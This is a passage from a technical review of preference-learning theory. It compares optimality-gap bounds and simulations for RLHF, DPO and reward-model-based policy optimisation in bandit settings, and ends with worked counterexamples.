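where $\pi^*$ is the best unpenalised policy. The vector $v$ is a fixed reference point. Comparisons reveal only differences, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

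The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the optimal policy and does not depend on how well they cover bad policies. In the three-action example, with action 2 as the reference point, the factor is almost 1 for action 1 and $\sqrt n$ for action 3. The $\sqrt n$ cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in front, so the discount on action 3 does not shrink as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF plays a similar role, since it keeps the policy near answers that are represented in the data.

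They also prove a lower bound. When $d>6$ and $n$ is large enough, no method can guarantee a gap below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on every problem with coverage factor at most $\Lambda$. Pessimistic maximum likelihood therefore has the best possible rate up to a constant.

Their simulation runs the greedy and the pessimistic policy on the four-action bandit from the proof, with $n$ from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As $n$ grows, the reward error shrinks and the pessimistic policy's gap falls towards zero, but the greedy policy's gap does not shrink. This confirms the predicted separation on a problem built to produce it. The simulation does not measure how often the greedy policy would fail on less contrived datasets.

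### Two bounds for RLHF and DPO

Nika and colleagues carry this analysis over to the penalised objective and add DPO. They write $d_R$ for the number of reward features and $d_P$ for the number of policy features. The reward must be realisable, the reference policy log-linear, and the policy features able to express everything the reward features can. An oracle solves each optimisation problem exactly. Leaving out the factors for coverage, label noise and confidence, the bounds on the plain optimality gap are

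$$\text{RLHF: }\ \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \frac{d_P}{\beta n}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where KL is the divergence from the reference policy to the best unpenalised policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The first term in each is the estimation error. The second is the price of maximising a penalised objective when the score is the plain reward.

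The RLHF term follows from the reward bound, because a policy that is optimal for the fitted reward loses at most that reward's error, which is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. For DPO, the identity behind the closed form makes the regularised gap equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the learned policy to the penalised optimum. DPO estimates $\beta\theta$ with an error of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the error in $\theta$ is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}/\beta$. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error in $\theta$, so the gap is of order $\beta\cdot d_P/(\beta^2n)=d_P/(\beta n)$. Nika and colleagues reach the same order through the smoothness of the log-sum-exp function.

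RLHF can remove its second term by setting $\beta$ close to zero, but DPO cannot, because its first term would diverge. Choosing $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ balances DPO's two terms and gives a bound of the same order.

The table uses $d_R=5$ and $d_P=50$ and sets every omitted constant to 1. The reference policy is uniform over four actions and the best policy puts all its probability on one of them, so the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference is $\log 4\approx1.39$.

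| Term | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF estimation, $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | 0.071 | 0.0071 |
| DPO estimation at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| Penalty term at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/n}$ | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| DPO estimation at that $\beta$ | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Penalty term at that $\beta$ | 0.31 | 0.031 |

At a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, the two estimation terms cross at $n=d_P^2/(\beta^2d_R)=50{,}000$. The penalty term is far larger than either at that sample size, so the crossing would be hard to see in the plain gap. With $\beta$ tuned, DPO's estimation term is $\sqrt{10}$ times RLHF's at every sample size, because DPO has ten times as many parameters to fit.

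None of these numbers is an estimate of an actual gap. If the reward parameter can have length up to 1, the label-noise factor multiplies the RLHF term by 9.5. If the comparisons cover the five feature directions evenly, with differences of length 1, the coverage factor multiplies it by another 2.2. Together, these factors raise the term from 0.071 to 1.5, which is more than any policy can lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

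Ranking the methods by their bounds is also risky. Under the theorem's assumptions, if $d_R=d_P$ and neither feature map contains redundant features, each map is a linear transformation of the other. Exact RLHF and exact DPO then produce the same policy at the same $\beta$, just as they do with identical features. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems better on small samples and DPO on large ones when $d_R=d_P$, but both bounds apply to the same policy, so this apparent trade-off comes from differences between the two proofs. The methods can differ statistically only if $d_P>d_R$.

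### Inexact solvers and a reward outside the class

Nika and colleagues next replace the oracle with gradient methods. After $t$ steps, the squared error is at most of order $(1-1/n)^t$ for the reward fit and $\tfrac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO. RLHF's policy stage, which uses a gradient rescaled by the policy features, has error at most of order $e^{-t}/\beta$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound for the reward fit halves about every 690 steps, and the bound for DPO about every 6,900.

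The guarantees get weaker as $n$ grows, probably more because of the proof than the algorithms. Since the loss is an average over comparisons, its curvature does not shrink with $n$ if the comparisons are well spread, and gradient descent should need about as many steps for 100,000 comparisons as for 1,000.

The last bandit result drops the assumption that the reward is linear. Let $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ be the largest error of the best linear approximation over all contexts and actions. RLHF's bound gains a constant $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, so with $\epsilon_{\text{app}}=0.05$, for example, it stays above 0.1 however much data there is. DPO's bound gains the smaller of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a term proportional to $\beta$. That term vanishes as $n$ grows if $\beta$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

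DPO has this advantage only if the policy class contains the penalised optimum, so the policy features must capture what the reward features miss. If instead the reward is realisable and the policy class is restricted, DPO is the method that can fail even with unlimited data. Also, $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is only an upper bound. Where the best action's reward exceeds every other action's by more than this amount, the best linear approximation still ranks that action first, so an unpenalised policy that follows the approximation loses no reward.

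### Reading a rate from a plot

Since the constants are unknown, a simulation cannot usefully compare a measured gap with the value of a bound. It can compare how the two change. If the gap equals $c\,n^{-a}$, then

$$\log(\text{gap})=\log c-a\log n ,$$

so on logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line with slope $-a$. The constant $c$ moves the line up or down without tilting it. A hundredfold increase in $n$ cuts the gap tenfold if the slope is $-\tfrac12$ and a hundredfold if it is $-1$.

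In the first series, the experimenter changes only $n$, keeping the problem, $\beta$ and the solver fixed, and averages many runs at each value. A second series changes only $d$, and a third only $\beta$. The series in $d$ needs the most care because extra features can also change the coverage and the spread of the rewards, and therefore the label noise. Unless the experimenter rescales to hold these constant, the slope combines their effects with the effect of $d$.

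If one term of the gap does not shrink as $n$ grows, the log-log plot of the gap against $n$ will curve. In the table above, DPO's two terms at $\beta=0.1$ add up to 0.64 at $n=1{,}000$ and 0.14 at $n=100{,}000$. A line through these two points has a slope of about $-0.3$, although the estimation term falls with slope $-1$. Scoring the regularised gap avoids this problem because it excludes the penalty term.

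A slope that matches the theorem supports the bound, because the gap shrank at least as fast as predicted over the range tested, but it does not show that the bound is tight. The measured gap may be thousands of times smaller than the bound, and a match in $n$ does not test the dependence on $d$, $\beta$ and coverage. Tightness also concerns the best possible method on the hardest problems, whereas a simulation runs chosen methods on chosen problems. Establishing tightness requires a lower bound, such as the one that Zhu and colleagues prove.

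On an easy problem the gap can shrink faster than the bound requires. In the trigonometric bandit of Li and colleagues, a greedy policy with matching features only has to locate the threshold at $x=0.352$. The two best actions have almost equal rewards near the threshold, so the gap grows with the square of the threshold error, with a factor of roughly 5.3 calculated from the reward formula. The threshold error falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the gap should fall like $1/n$. A slope of $-1$ on a log-log plot would be consistent with a $1/\sqrt n$ bound and show that the bound is loose for this problem.

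Comparing upper bounds can rank methods in the wrong order, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. Labellers sometimes rank $K$ answers at once. One estimator uses the probability of the full ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits the ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. The bound for the full-ranking estimator contains an extra factor of $K^2$, which is 81 for $K=9$, so that estimator looks much worse when judged by the bounds.

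In their simulation, Zhu and colleagues drew features and the true parameter from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and varied $n$ from 10 to 500. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error at both $K=4$ and $K=9$, with a larger advantage at $K=9$. Zhu and colleagues attribute the factor to a loose proof. A separate calculation of the two estimators' large-sample variances correctly predicts which one has the smaller error.

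### A tabular test of where the error ends up

In *Beyond RLHF*, the hidden reward is $\gamma\log\pi^*(a\mid x)$ and the goal is to match the target policy $\pi^*$. The paper gives a bound of order $1/n$ on the KL divergence from the target for three methods: fitting the policy to the preferences by maximum likelihood, distilling a fitted reward model into the policy, and a corrected form of RLHF that adds a bonus of $\gamma$ times the policy's entropy.

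The proof for the likelihood method first bounds the mean squared error of the fitted preference probabilities by $4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. It then converts this into a bound on the squared error in log-probabilities, using a coverage assumption to extend the bound from the sampled answers to those likely under the target. The KL divergence is at most a constant times that squared error, so its bound also shrinks as $1/n$. An earlier proof took a square root in this last step, which would give a rate of only $1/\sqrt n$.

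The experiment compares ordinary and corrected RLHF on the ten-by-ten table described earlier, with $\gamma=0.5$. The target and reference policies are softmax functions of independent normal draws with standard deviation 0.1, so both are close to uniform. The sample size runs from $2^5$ to $2^{16}$, with $\beta$ tuned for each method at each size. Ordinary RLHF's error levels off above zero, while the corrected version's error keeps falling towards zero.

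The published settings give a rough estimate of where ordinary RLHF should stop improving. With unlimited data, its policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi^*)^{\gamma/\beta}$. No choice of $\beta$ removes the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ without also exaggerating the target's preferences. The best choice is about $\beta=\gamma$, which leaves an expected divergence from the target of about 0.0045. The untrained reference policy starts at about 0.009, so ordinary RLHF can at best halve the divergence. The corrected policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}(\pi^*)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$, which approaches the target as $\beta$ goes to zero.

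The experiment is weaker evidence for the $1/n$ rate. The rewards are so similar that the better action wins a typical comparison only about 52% of the time. If the labelled pairs are nearly uniform, an unpenalised fit has an expected divergence of roughly $360/n$, so it beats the untrained reference only above about 40,000 comparisons. The largest sample is 65,536. Over most of the range, a well-tuned $\beta$ should keep the policy near the reference, and a slope of $-1$ would only begin to appear at the end. A larger spread of rewards would have made the predicted rate visible with far fewer comparisons.

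### Two effects with a control for each

The experiment in *Pointwise or Pairwise* varies the factors that affect performance in its theory, rather than the sample size. The learner here sees numerical rewards for several actions in each context. It uses least squares to fit either the rewards themselves (pointwise) or the differences in reward between actions in the same context (pairwise). For linear rewards, the pointwise bound includes a misspecification error that the pairwise bound does not. The pairwise bound depends on how much the features differ within a context, and it gets worse when the data contain few comparisons between the actions that matter. Neither method should therefore perform better in every setting.

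The testbed has five-dimensional contexts and eight actions at the corners of a cube. Its 15 features are products of context and action coordinates. In the main experiment, the true value depends only on which of two opposite faces of the cube the action lies on. The policy that supplies the data favours one face in each context and picks from the other with probability $q$. When $q$ is small, the pairwise method gets few useful comparisons, while the pointwise method's features remain equally well covered. The second control parameter is $b$, the size of the context-only nuisance reward, which biases only the pointwise fit.

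Each dataset has 200 contexts with eight sampled actions each. At $q=0.02$, all eight actions come from the same face in about 85% of contexts, so only about 30 contexts include both faces. The experiment used eight random problems, with 20 datasets per problem for each setting, and evaluated the greedy policies on 10,000 new contexts. The table gives the pointwise method's optimality gap minus the pairwise method's, so a negative value means the pointwise method did better.

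| | $b=0$ | $b=0.25$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ | $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0$ | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| $q=0.02$ | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| $q=0.10$ | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| $q=0.50$ | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

The simulations show both predicted effects. Without a nuisance reward, the pointwise method did better in all eight problems at every positive $q$ tested, and its lead shrank as $q$ grew. With a nuisance reward, the pairwise method did better at every $q$ from 0.02 to 0.2. At $q=0.5$ the data cover both faces equally, the nuisance no longer biases the pointwise fit, and the two methods perform almost equally.

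Calculated from the reward formula, the best policy in this testbed earns about 0.84 on average and a random one earns 0. The pointwise method's lead of 0.004 at $q=0.02$ is about half a per cent of this difference, while the pairwise method's lead at $b=2$ is about 30%. The row $q=0$ is an extreme case in which the data never compare the two faces within a context, and the pairwise method does no better than chance.

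The pointwise method's bias also grew in proportion to $b$, as the theory predicts, from 0.129 at $b=0.25$ to 1.036 at $b=2$. Its loss in reward grew faster at first, and doubling $b$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplied the difference at $q=0.02$ by more than four. This is because, as in the trigonometric bandit, small errors change the chosen action only where the actions are almost equally good.

A further series moved the true value towards a direction that the data cover well, keeping $q=0.02$, $b=0$ and the total variation within a context fixed. When the value depended only on that direction, both methods had a gap of 0.0003. The pairwise method therefore does worse when the data vary too little along the direction that determines the reward.

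Each cause has its own control, so this design can show which one produces a reversal, unlike a plot against $n$. The design tests the sign of each effect much better than its size. With constants set to 1, the leading terms of the two bounds are equal at about 0.0023 when $q=0.02$ and $b=0$, and the term for poor within-context coverage adds only 0.0004 to the pairwise bound.

### Predictions that still lack a simulation

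No published simulation appears to vary $d_R$ and $d_P$ separately to test the central comparison by Nika and colleagues. None appears to test the choice of $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the step counts, or the constant error that RLHF should keep when the reward is not linear. The tabular experiment in *Beyond RLHF* omits the likelihood and distillation methods, so it does not test the theory's prediction that corrected RLHF needs less data than either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* keeps the sample size fixed in its synthetic experiment and lists the Bradley–Terry version as future work.

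An experimenter could easily test the dimension prediction by keeping a reward with five features and adding irrelevant features to the policy, raising $d_P$ from 5 to 50. At $d_P=5$, exact RLHF and exact DPO should coincide at the same $\beta$, which checks the code. As $d_P$ grows, DPO should fall behind exact RLHF, and its best $\beta$ should drop tenfold each time $n$ rises a hundredfold.

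## Simulations that compare reward models with direct optimisation

Li and colleagues built the trigonometric bandit to test whether a policy benefits from training on data without preference labels, which they call out-of-preference data. These data can be unlabelled actions in the labelled contexts or new contexts. A reward model can score both kinds, so two-stage RLHF can train on them, whereas DPO uses only the labelled pairs.

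### Three methods in three bandits

The experiments compare DPO with two versions of two-stage RLHF. The first, RMB-PO (reward-model-based policy optimisation), fits a reward model and then maximises the penalised objective in the labelled contexts, taking every available action into account. The second, RMB-PO+, uses the same reward model but optimises the policy in $m$ new contexts. The new contexts require more computation but no more labelling, since all three methods use the same $n$ comparisons.

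Li and colleagues ran the linear bandit once with the same features for reward and policy and once with the sine and cosine swapped in the policy's features. A third experiment replaced the linear functions with neural networks. All three used a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.01$. The table gives the optimality gaps, averaged over ten random seeds, where smaller is better.

| Experiment | $n$ | $m$ | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
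|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 20 | 200 | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| Linear, mismatched features | 20 | 200 | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |
| Neural | 50 | 500 | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row. Going from DPO to RMB-PO cuts the gap by 20%, 42% and 26%. Adding new contexts cuts it by a further 5% in both linear experiments and by 43% in the neural one. The evidence for adding new contexts therefore comes mostly from the neural bandit.

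In the linear bandit with mismatched features, DPO has a gap of 0.4871, only a little better than the 0.59 of a policy that ignores the context and always chooses action 0. With shared features, all three methods come within 5% of the best policy's average reward of 1.86.

### An explanation from three errors

Li and colleagues treat all three methods as approximations to maximising the true expected reward, with three sources of error. The reward model is wrong because labels are scarce, and the averages over actions and over contexts may be inaccurate because they use only some of the actions and contexts. In their account, RMB-PO reduces the error over actions by summing over all actions, and RMB-PO+ also reduces the error over contexts.

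Proposition 1 in the 2024 revision of the paper supports this account by comparing upper bounds on the gaps at $\beta=0$. A short derivation, which is not the paper's own proof, shows how such a bound works. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise the fitted reward averaged over $m$ contexts, and let $\pi^\circ$ be the best policy in the class. Write $\varepsilon_r$ for the largest error that the reward model makes in any policy's value, and $\varepsilon_m$ for the largest error that comes from using $m$ contexts instead of all of them. Each policy's estimated value is then within $\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_m$ of its true value. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated value,

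$$V(\pi^\circ)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_m .$$

For a simple policy class, $\varepsilon_m$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, so using ten times as many contexts reduces it by a factor of about 3.2 but does not change the reward error $\varepsilon_r$.

A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, and the choice of $\beta=0$ matters. At that value the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every policy, so a statement about DPO can only describe a limit. For the reward-based methods, $\beta=0$ removes the penalty that makes the solution unique. Any policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward in all 20 labelled contexts then maximises the objective, whatever it does in other contexts, so new contexts can add information. At $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the penalty determines the solution in every context when the features are shared.

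### With shared features, the exact solutions coincide

With shared features and a uniform reference policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same exact solution, $\theta=\hat\omega/\beta$, where $\hat\omega$ is the fitted reward parameter. This $\theta$ gives the best penalised policy in every context, so it is also optimal on average over the 20 labelled contexts, over 200 new ones, and over the full distribution. RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ therefore have the same solution too.

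For example, if the 20 labels give $\hat\omega=(1.3,0.8)$, then DPO, RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ all have the exact solution $\theta=(130,80)$. All three policies switch from action 3 to action 0 at $x\approx0.451$ instead of 0.352 and have a gap of about 0.05. The error comes entirely from the labels, so adding unlabelled contexts cannot reduce it.

Several theoretical papers prove versions of this result. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two-stage and direct methods have the same optima whenever the reward class and the policy class describe the same set of reward functions. The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, though a version with a reference policy also requires the relevant optimal policies to lie in the policy class. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the correspondence for labellers with differing preferences,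 so the labels need not come from a single Bradley–Terry reward, but both methods must use the same regularisation strength, as they do here.

Two papers qualify the equivalence, but neither explains the shared-feature result. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy respects human preferences. With a uniform reference policy, the RLHF-optimal policy keeps the reward's ranking, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ increases with $r$. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also reduces DPO with log-linear policies to logistic regression, but proves a better bound for RLHF. The bound is better because RLHF uses pessimism, and so requires coverage of only one good policy instead of the whole class. Neither of Li and colleagues' reward-based methods uses pessimism.

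The equivalence requires a finite fit, which does not exist if some parameter orders every labelled pair correctly. Such datasets should be uncommon with 20 comparisons. A quarter of the pairs compare an action with itself and cannot be misordered, and the true reward orders about 74% of the others correctly, so it makes no mistakes in only about $0.805^{20}$, or 1%, of datasets. Other parameters sometimes order every pair correctly when the true one does not, so the share of datasets without a finite fit is somewhat higher. The reported training accuracy of 60% to 80% also suggests that most fits were finite, although it would understate the fit if same-action pairs counted as errors.

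Label noise alone could produce gaps as large as the reported ones. A large-sample calculation from the reward formula gives standard errors of about 0.6 and 2.0 for the two fitted weights, whose true values are 1 and 2. These errors shift the threshold enough to produce an average gap of about 0.09. The approximation is crude for errors this large, but the result is close to all three reported values. This noise affects the three exact solutions identically, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

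### How far the optimiser travels

The difference most likely arises because AdaGrad, which trains the policies with a step size of 0.1, stopped before reaching the optimum. The paper does not report the number of steps.

AdaGrad divides each update by the square root of the sum of past squared gradients. With a constant gradient, update $t$ moves a parameter by $0.1/\sqrt t$, so $T$ updates move it by about $0.2\sqrt T$. The exact optimum for the true reward is $(100,200)$. Reaching 100 would take about 250,000 updates and reaching 200 about a million, or more if the gradient shrinks on the way.

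A constant gradient is a good approximation for DPO in the early part of training. The gradient of its loss is

$$-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-\beta\theta^\top\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. At $\theta=(4,4)$ and $\beta=0.01$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\theta^\top\Delta_i)$ is still between 0.47 and 0.53 for every possible pair, almost the same as its starting value of 0.5. DPO receives little corrective feedback until $\theta$ approaches $1/\beta=100$.

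Because AdaGrad scales each coordinate by its own past gradients, the two parameters also move at nearly the same speed. A run that starts from zero moves diagonally, towards $(1,1)$ with shared features, although the correct direction is $(1,2)$. With mismatched features, it moves towards $(-1,-1)$.

The next table shows the gaps that would result from stopping on these diagonals. These values come from numerically integrating the published formulas and are not reported in the paper. They assume a start at zero and enough labels to give both gradients the right sign.

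| DPO run | Size of each parameter | Gap, shared features | Gap, mismatched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 400 steps | 4.0 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 steps | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Exact solution, unlimited labels | – | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Reported by Li and colleagues | – | 0.0865 | 0.4871 |

A few hundred steps would give gaps close to the reported ones in both experiments, so an ordinary training budget could produce DPO's poor results even if its objective had no disadvantage. The calculation does not identify how many steps Li and colleagues used, because it leaves out the errors from 20 noisy labels.

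The reward-based methods have the same distant optimum, but they start correcting mistakes much sooner than DPO. Their gradient depends on the policy's current action probabilities, which change substantially once $\theta$ is of order 1. If the policy is choosing the wrong action in some context, the gradient there starts to counter the mistake. After the same number of updates, DPO would still be moving in nearly its initial direction. This could explain why RMB-PO beats DPO even with shared features.

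It could also explain the small additional gain from new contexts. Twenty random contexts lie about 0.05 apart on average. Once the policy picks the action with the highest fitted reward in all of them, moving its switching point between two neighbouring contexts hardly changes the objective. The KL penalty determines the exact point in principle, but at a distance of 0.025 from the tie, the rewards of the two best actions differ by 0.26, and the penalised optimum gives the worse action a relative probability of about $e^{-26}$. An optimiser that stops early cannot resolve a probability that small. An error of 0.05 in the switching point lowers the reward by about 0.013, while an error of 0.005, the average spacing of 200 contexts, lowers it by about 0.0001. The reported difference between RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ is 0.0036, so a more accurate switching point could account for it.

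Differences in random initialisation might also contribute, since the runs probably stop far from the optimum. Publishing each method's gap on each seed would help, because the three gaps should be equal on every seed if the solutions are exact.

### Mismatched features give DPO a real disadvantage

Swapping the sine and cosine in the policy's features breaks the equivalence. The reward model can still represent the true reward, but the policy has to pass through actions 2 and 1 on its way from action 3 to action 0. The best greedy policy in the class therefore has a gap of about 0.08, and neither more labels nor more contexts can remove this part of each gap reported in this experiment.

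With unlimited labels and an exact optimiser, the reward-based methods would reach approximately this limit, because they choose the policy by its expected reward. DPO instead chooses the policy that best reproduces the label probabilities. When the features cannot reproduce them all, DPO has to compromise among the six pairs of actions in all contexts, including comparisons between actions 1 and 2, which do not matter to the best policy.

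The effect of this compromise can be calculated by solving the logistic regression with the swapped features and infinitely many labels, which gives $\beta\theta\approx(-0.45,-3.45)$. The resulting policy chooses action 3 up to $x\approx0.18$, action 2 up to 0.29, action 1 up to 0.42, and action 0 after that. It switches from action 3 far too early, since that action is best up to 0.352. The policy's gap is about 0.15, almost twice that of the best greedy policy in the class.

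This is an example of Shi and colleagues' result that DPO can find a worse policy than RLHF when only the policy class is misspecified. The disadvantage here is about 0.07, whereas the reported difference between DPO and RMB-PO is 0.20. The experiment therefore gets the direction of the effect right, but the size of the reported difference probably also reflects the small sample and unfinished optimisation. On the AdaGrad diagonal, DPO's gap is still about 0.40 after 1,000 steps, and most of the excess over 0.15 would disappear with a long enough run.

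RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ are also far from the limit, with reported gaps of 0.28 and 0.27. Some of the excess must come from the reward model, which is trained on only 20 labels, and some may come from the policy optimisation, which is not convex. Li and colleagues cite a property called gradient domination, under which a policy with a near-zero gradient is close to optimal. Proofs of that property usually assume a policy class rich enough to improve the choice in each context, and a class that cannot represent the optimal policy may lack the property.

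New contexts can help in this experiment even with a perfect optimiser, because the policy cannot be right everywhere and the best compromise depends on how often each context occurs. If several of the 20 labelled contexts fall between 0.35 and 0.5, RMB-PO will give too much weight to that region and accept worse choices elsewhere. A sample of 200 contexts represents the uniform distribution more closely. The benefit should be small because the swapped policy has only two parameters, and only their ratio determines where it switches. The reported improvement is small, at 0.0143.

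### The neural bandit

The third experiment uses a larger problem. Each context consists of 50 numbers drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$, and there are ten one-hot encoded actions. The true reward is a fixed neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The learned reward model and the policy are networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, trained with Adam at a step size of $10^{-3}$. Each network has to learn its own features from 50 comparisons, whereas the experimenter chose the features in the earlier experiments.

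The equivalence argument does not determine the result here. Counting only the 50 context inputs, the first two layers of a network contain at least $50\times64+64\times64=7{,}296$ weights. Such a network can probably order all 50 labelled pairs correctly, in which case no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, and the fitted function depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and the stopping time. The reward model and the DPO policy can therefore make different predictions in new contexts even if both fit every label.

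This also changes the effect of adding new contexts. In the linear bandit with shared features, a policy that matched the reward model in a few well-chosen contexts would match it everywhere. But a neural policy trained on 50 points in a 50-dimensional space can choose the action with the highest fitted reward at every training point and still choose actions with lower fitted reward elsewhere. RMB-PO+ uses the reward model to score actions in 500 new contexts and trains the policy on those scores, in effect copying more of the reward model's behaviour into the policy.

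Li and colleagues likewise warn in their conclusion that a policy may conflict with its own reward model outside the preference data. They compare the problem with imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains only on the recorded situations, much as DPO trains only on labelled pairs. Adversarial imitation methods infer a reward and use it to train in situations the records do not cover. Xu and colleagues had earlier proved that such methods can outperform behavioural cloning.

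How much the policy gains from copying the reward model depends on how accurate the model's scores are. New contexts cannot correct a mistaken reward model, and they make the policy reproduce its errors more closely. Generalisation is easier in this testbed because all contexts come from the same distribution and the true reward comes from a smaller network of the same general kind. In the 2023 version of the experiment, using twice as many new contexts as labelled ones improved on RMB-PO, and using more added little, as one would expect if the remaining error lay in the reward model.

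Swamy and colleagues found an even smaller effect in a language model trained to summarise text. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts on which a reward model supplied labels, the win rate barely changed. They argue that reward models have an advantage mainly when the reward is simpler than the optimal policy, because fitting the reward first then narrows the search. This explanation does not easily apply to the neural bandit. With one decision per context and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy's scores are the rewards divided by $\beta$, so the policy is no more complicated than the reward.

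The small $\beta$ could again make DPO harder to optimise than the reward model. To represent a reward difference of 1, the policy network has to produce a difference of 100 between its scores, while the reward network only has to produce a difference of 1. Adam limits how fast the weights can grow in much the same way as AdaGrad, so training may stop well before the DPO network fits the labels as closely as the reward network does. The paper does not measure how much of the gap between 0.4353 and 0.3230 comes from this.

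The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that the relative merits of DPO and two-stage RLHF depend on how expressive the models are, how much data is available and whether the models are misspecified. The neural bandit differs from the linear one in all three respects and also uses a different optimiser. Its results are evidence that new contexts can help a flexible policy, but they cannot show which of these differences made new contexts so much more valuable than in the linear bandit.

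### How to separate the method from the optimiser

Li and colleagues' claim that new data help is sound when the policy class forces a compromise between contexts, or when the policy is flexible enough to differ from its reward model outside the training contexts. They also conclude that new data help even when the policy has the same good features as the reward model, but this is false for exact solutions at $\beta=0.01$. Their shared-feature result is better read as evidence about unfinished training.

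Rerunning the linear experiment with the optimiser working on $u=\beta\theta$ instead of $\theta$ would test this reading. The target for shared features would move from $(100,200)$ to $(1,2)$. The objective and its solution would stay the same, but AdaGrad could cover the distance in roughly a hundred steps if the gradient stays nearly constant, and in a few thousand if it shrinks. Alternatively, a convex solver could fit DPO, as it already does the reward model. With either change and enough optimisation, the three methods should have equal gaps on every shared-feature seed with a finite fit.

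With mismatched features, the methods should still differ as $n$ grows, with the reward-based methods' gaps falling towards 0.08 and DPO's towards 0.15. The difference between RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ should shrink, because in this design a larger $n$ also gives RMB-PO more labelled contexts to optimise on. To isolate the value of new contexts, an experimenter would have to hold the reward model fixed, or give both methods the true reward, and vary only $m$.

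## Small constructed cases in which a method must fail

A simulation average describes how a method performs on the problems the experimenter drew, while a constructed case tests a universal claim. For example, a single counterexample can refute the claim that DPO and two-stage RLHF always reach equally good policies when data are unlimited. Such a counterexample can be small enough to solve by hand, which removes the label noise and unfinished optimisation that complicate Li and colleagues' comparison.

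A single constructed failure doesn't show how often a method fails, because whoever builds the case chooses rewards and features that make the method fail, and practical problems may rarely resemble them. The failure may also be tiny. One counterexample below proves that one method is strictly better than another, but their scores differ by only about five millionths.

### Two good actions that cannot both gain

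Shi and colleagues use one context and three actions. Actions 1 and 2 both have reward $r>0$, and action 3 has reward 0. The reference policy is uniform. The policy is log-linear, and the feature vector of action 3 lies halfway between the other two. A single feature with $\psi(1)=1$, $\psi(2)=-1$ and $\psi(3)=0$ meets this condition and gives

$$\pi_\theta\propto(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1).$$

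The two-feature version in the paper, with vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, produces the same set of policies. The ideal policy gives actions 1 and 2 equal probability, higher than that of action 3, but no $\theta$ achieves this. A positive $\theta$ raises the probability of action 1 relative to action 3 and lowers that of action 2 by the same factor.

Suppose that DPO has unlimited labels, spread evenly over the three pairs. Its implicit reward differences are $2\beta\theta$ for action 1 against 2, $\beta\theta$ for 1 against 3, and $-\beta\theta$ for 2 against 3. Actions 1 and 2 each win half of their comparisons with each other, and each beats action 3 with probability $p=\sigma(r)$. The loss is therefore

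$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L(\theta)=&-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(2\beta\theta)+\log\sigma(-2\beta\theta)\big]\\&-\big[p\log\sigma(\beta\theta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\theta)\big]\\&-\big[p\log\sigma(-\beta\theta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(\beta\theta)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The last two lines add up to $-\log\sigma(\beta\theta)-\log\sigma(-\beta\theta)$. Because $p$ cancels, this sum doesn't depend on the reward $r$. It is convex and symmetric around zero, so its minimum is at $\theta=0$. DPO therefore returns the uniform policy and picks the worthless action a third of the time, however large $r$ is.

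RLHF starts with a reward model that has one number per action, so it learns the rewards exactly. It then maximises

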